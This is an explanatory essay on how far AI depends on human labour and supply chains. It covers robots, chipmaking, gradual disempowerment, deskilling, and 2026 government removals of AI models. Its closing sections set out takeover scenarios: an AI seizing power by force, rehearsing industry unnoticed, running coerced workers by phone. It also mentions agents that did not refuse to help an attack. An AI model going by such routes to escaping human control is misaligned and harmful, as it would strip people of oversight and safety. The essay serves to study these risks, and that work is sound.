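These figures come from the companies and cover repetitive tasks in prepared workplaces. They support Cotra's view that robots' skills can improve fast, and Lee's expectation that automation will reach 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave someone standing by for the rest.

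Robots may not need human-like hands for much of this work. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. In Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*, the robot maker Agility says its customers care more about strength and durability, and that a simple gripper has suited them best so far. But Agility's robots mostly move materials, and repairing a machine in a cramped space requires more dexterity.

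The number of robots matters too. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 13,318 humanoids in 2025. If shipments doubled every year and no robot ever wore out, the world would have about 27 million by the end of 2035, 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2041. Techstrong also cites a report that UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person on selected tasks. At 50 per cent, 27 million robots would do the work of fewer than 14 million people working the same hours. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore plausible if AI needs only millions of robots, but would require much faster growth if it needs the 100 million or more that Lee has in mind.

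### One chip and its suppliers

An AI processor shows how much a self-sufficient population would have to keep running.

| Stage | What happens | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Furnaces and chemical plants turn quartz into very pure silicon, which wafer makers slice into discs | Mines, carbon, industrial chemicals, electricity |
| Printing | Machines project circuit patterns onto light-sensitive coatings | Lasers, precision mirrors, speciality chemicals, neon |
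| Etching and cleaning | Gases and liquids remove unwanted material, and water rinses the wafer | Gas suppliers, pumps, water treatment |
| Packaging | Factories join the processor to memory chips | Memory plants, circuit boards, bonding machines |
| Use | A data centre powers and cools the finished chip | Power stations, cooling equipment, fibre-optic cables |

Turning a bare wafer into a finished chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months, according to You On AI's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*. If each of a thousand steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37 per cent of the chips would survive, by the arithmetic of Kremer's model. The tablet-factory robot's success rate would be much too low for this work.

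Some inputs are hard to replace. The rinsing water has to be roughly a thousand times purer than drinking water, according to You On AI's *Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's capacity at about 65 machines a year, with a wait of 12 to 18 months for each. Less well-known steps can also hold up production. In 2024, Bain's *Technology Report* traced much of the recent pressure on the supply of AI processors to bottlenecks such as advanced packaging.

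The chip industry also relies on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn from experience and never write down. Lee thought that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that an AI processor lasts about five to seven years. If AI systems also needed decades to restart the factories, their chips would wear out first.

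Cotra gave two reasons to expect AI to do better. Companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts were still alive, because automating their work would be profitable. AI might also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, the transfer of knowledge is unfinished, and staff still have to tell AI tools which data to ignore, such as results from test chips that do not represent normal production.

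Collier raised the harder problem that thousands of obscure suppliers, unlike chip plants, are not valuable enough to justify training AI for their particular tasks. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do the work that nobody had automated separately. Her forecast for the whole supply chain therefore depends on how versatile robots become, even if chip plants automate early.

### How many people AI would need

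Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and thinks the number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work. Lee expects the number to stay far higher for a long time, because the remaining tasks are scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

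Suppose 10,000 mines, substations and cable stations each need an hour of human help a day. If people could help remotely, 1,250 working eight-hour days would be enough. If someone has to be at each site, it takes at least 10,000 people, or 30,000 to cover three shifts. One remote site could not keep a specialised repair robot busy, just as the Highlands could not keep Adam Smith's nailer busy. Scattered work therefore favours machines that can do many jobs, which is why Lee regards the number of humanoids as the best early sign that he is wrong.

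Cotra also thinks AI might do without humanoid robots. Systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that very capable AI would probably find some such method, but thinks it could take decades. Neither has much evidence, and the possibility makes it hard to rule out early self-sufficiency by looking only at robots.

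### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of their future even if AI never became self-sufficient. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But even a dictator needs workers and soldiers, so has some reason to keep them fed, trained and willing to obey. If AI did their work, that reason would weaken.

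About 60 per cent of US national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI replaced workers, they would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. They might still live well on investments or government payments. In a worse case, AI-run industries would outbid them for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford basic necessities.

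Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on governments to that of oil wealth. A state that lives on oil revenue does not need to tax its citizens much, so it can give them less attention. Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income, that replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Companies and states adopt AI because their rivals do and those that hold back fall behind, so all of this can happen even if no AI seeks power.

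Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People notice when they are losing influence, and they organise, protest and change laws. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the technology has its largest effects. This makes a smooth loss of human influence less likely, but does not show that the people resisting it would win. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but argue that competition would weaken it while AI gave governments better tools for suppressing it.

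### Working without AI

Dependence on AI is harder to reverse if people lose the skills they would need to work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials of AI's effect on such skills, with 1,222 people. In one trial, some participants practised fractions with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. They solved 71 per cent of the final problems, while people who had practised alone solved 77 per cent. Within the AI group, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

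Each session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to show the loss of an established skill. The trial is better evidence that AI can replace the practice through which people learn. The effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one study in which software engineers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz. In another study, access to an assistant raised people's later scores when they worked without it, mainly among those who had asked it to explain things.

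Doctors provide some evidence about established skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced specialists who used AI to help find bowel growths. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

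A Norwegian trial did not find this loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The trial was too small to exclude a fall of up to about five percentage points, so the two studies may not conflict.

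The way people organise their work around AI may also matter as much as their skill. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days. The participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards. Some also said they understood their work better. The study was small and deliberately recruited dependent users, so it cannot show how common these reactions are.

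Even if people have the skills to take over in an emergency, there may be too few of them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in junctions and blocked traffic. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the company's explanation that the cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. Each request was sensible, but so many came at once that staff could not keep up.

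### Switching AI off

Governments removed AI systems from use twice in 2026, which gives some idea of how hard this is to do. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by disabling them for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). They argued that it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added new safeguards (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

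The models were new, so few organisations could have come to rely on them. The US Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude for longer and found it harder to remove. In March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, it ordered staff and contractors to stop using Claude within six months. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed because they preferred Claude or expected the dispute to end. One contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

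Exchanging one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The department stopped using Claude by early October, about two months later than planned, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC. Meanwhile, it had expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI. A determined government can therefore remove one company's AI from important work in about seven months, but this one mostly replaced it with other companies' AI.

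### Protection or trap

AI Impacts argues that AI's dependence on people protects them, because an AI that killed everyone would also destroy the industries that kept it running. To be confident of surviving, it would first have to practise running chip plants and power grids, which people would notice more easily than a hidden intention. An AI that took power by force could also lose the cooperation of experts whose knowledge it needed. In *Silicon Leash*, dnhkng expects this to restrain even a superintelligent AI for at least a decade.

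Dependence among AI systems could add to the protection. A specialist that needs other systems for power, data or repairs can do little alone, and each system it asks for help might refuse or alert people. This works only if those systems are willing to refuse, and few of the established agents refused in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The protection argument also has a serious gap, because AI would need only some people, and they would not have to be free. Even 50 million workers would be less than 1 per cent of humanity, though they would need farmers and others to support them. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Lee agreed that AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but he doubted that people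 would put up with it. An AI also would not have to practise in secret if companies were already automating mines and factories for profit.

Critics of dependence see it as a trap, because people may become unable to switch AI off while AI gradually stops needing them. A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, suggests measuring dependence on both sides by how much output an industry would lose without its people, and how much without its machines. Each side can depend almost completely on the other. Farming would produce nothing without people, and would probably lose well over 90 per cent of its yield without modern machinery.

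Cotra defines adequacy as the point when machines can produce at least something without people. Parity comes when losing the AI would slow an industry more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. As farming shows, switching off the machines can become extremely harmful even before adequacy. After adequacy, people would lose their bargaining power, but switching AI off would harm them as much as before, so the two kinds of dependence would not balance each other for long.

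The best reply to this argument is that people can choose how dependent to become. They can keep several suppliers, practise working without AI and reserve some essential jobs for themselves. If Lee's forecast is right, they have decades to do so. The events of 2026 show that governments will act against a leading AI company even when users object.

But those governments could switch to other AI. A company or country that kept enough trained people to replace AI altogether could fall behind one that did not. The Pentagon staff who returned to Excel could still do their jobs, though more slowly, but a power grid or hospital that relied on AI for decisions every minute might have no slower method to fall back on.
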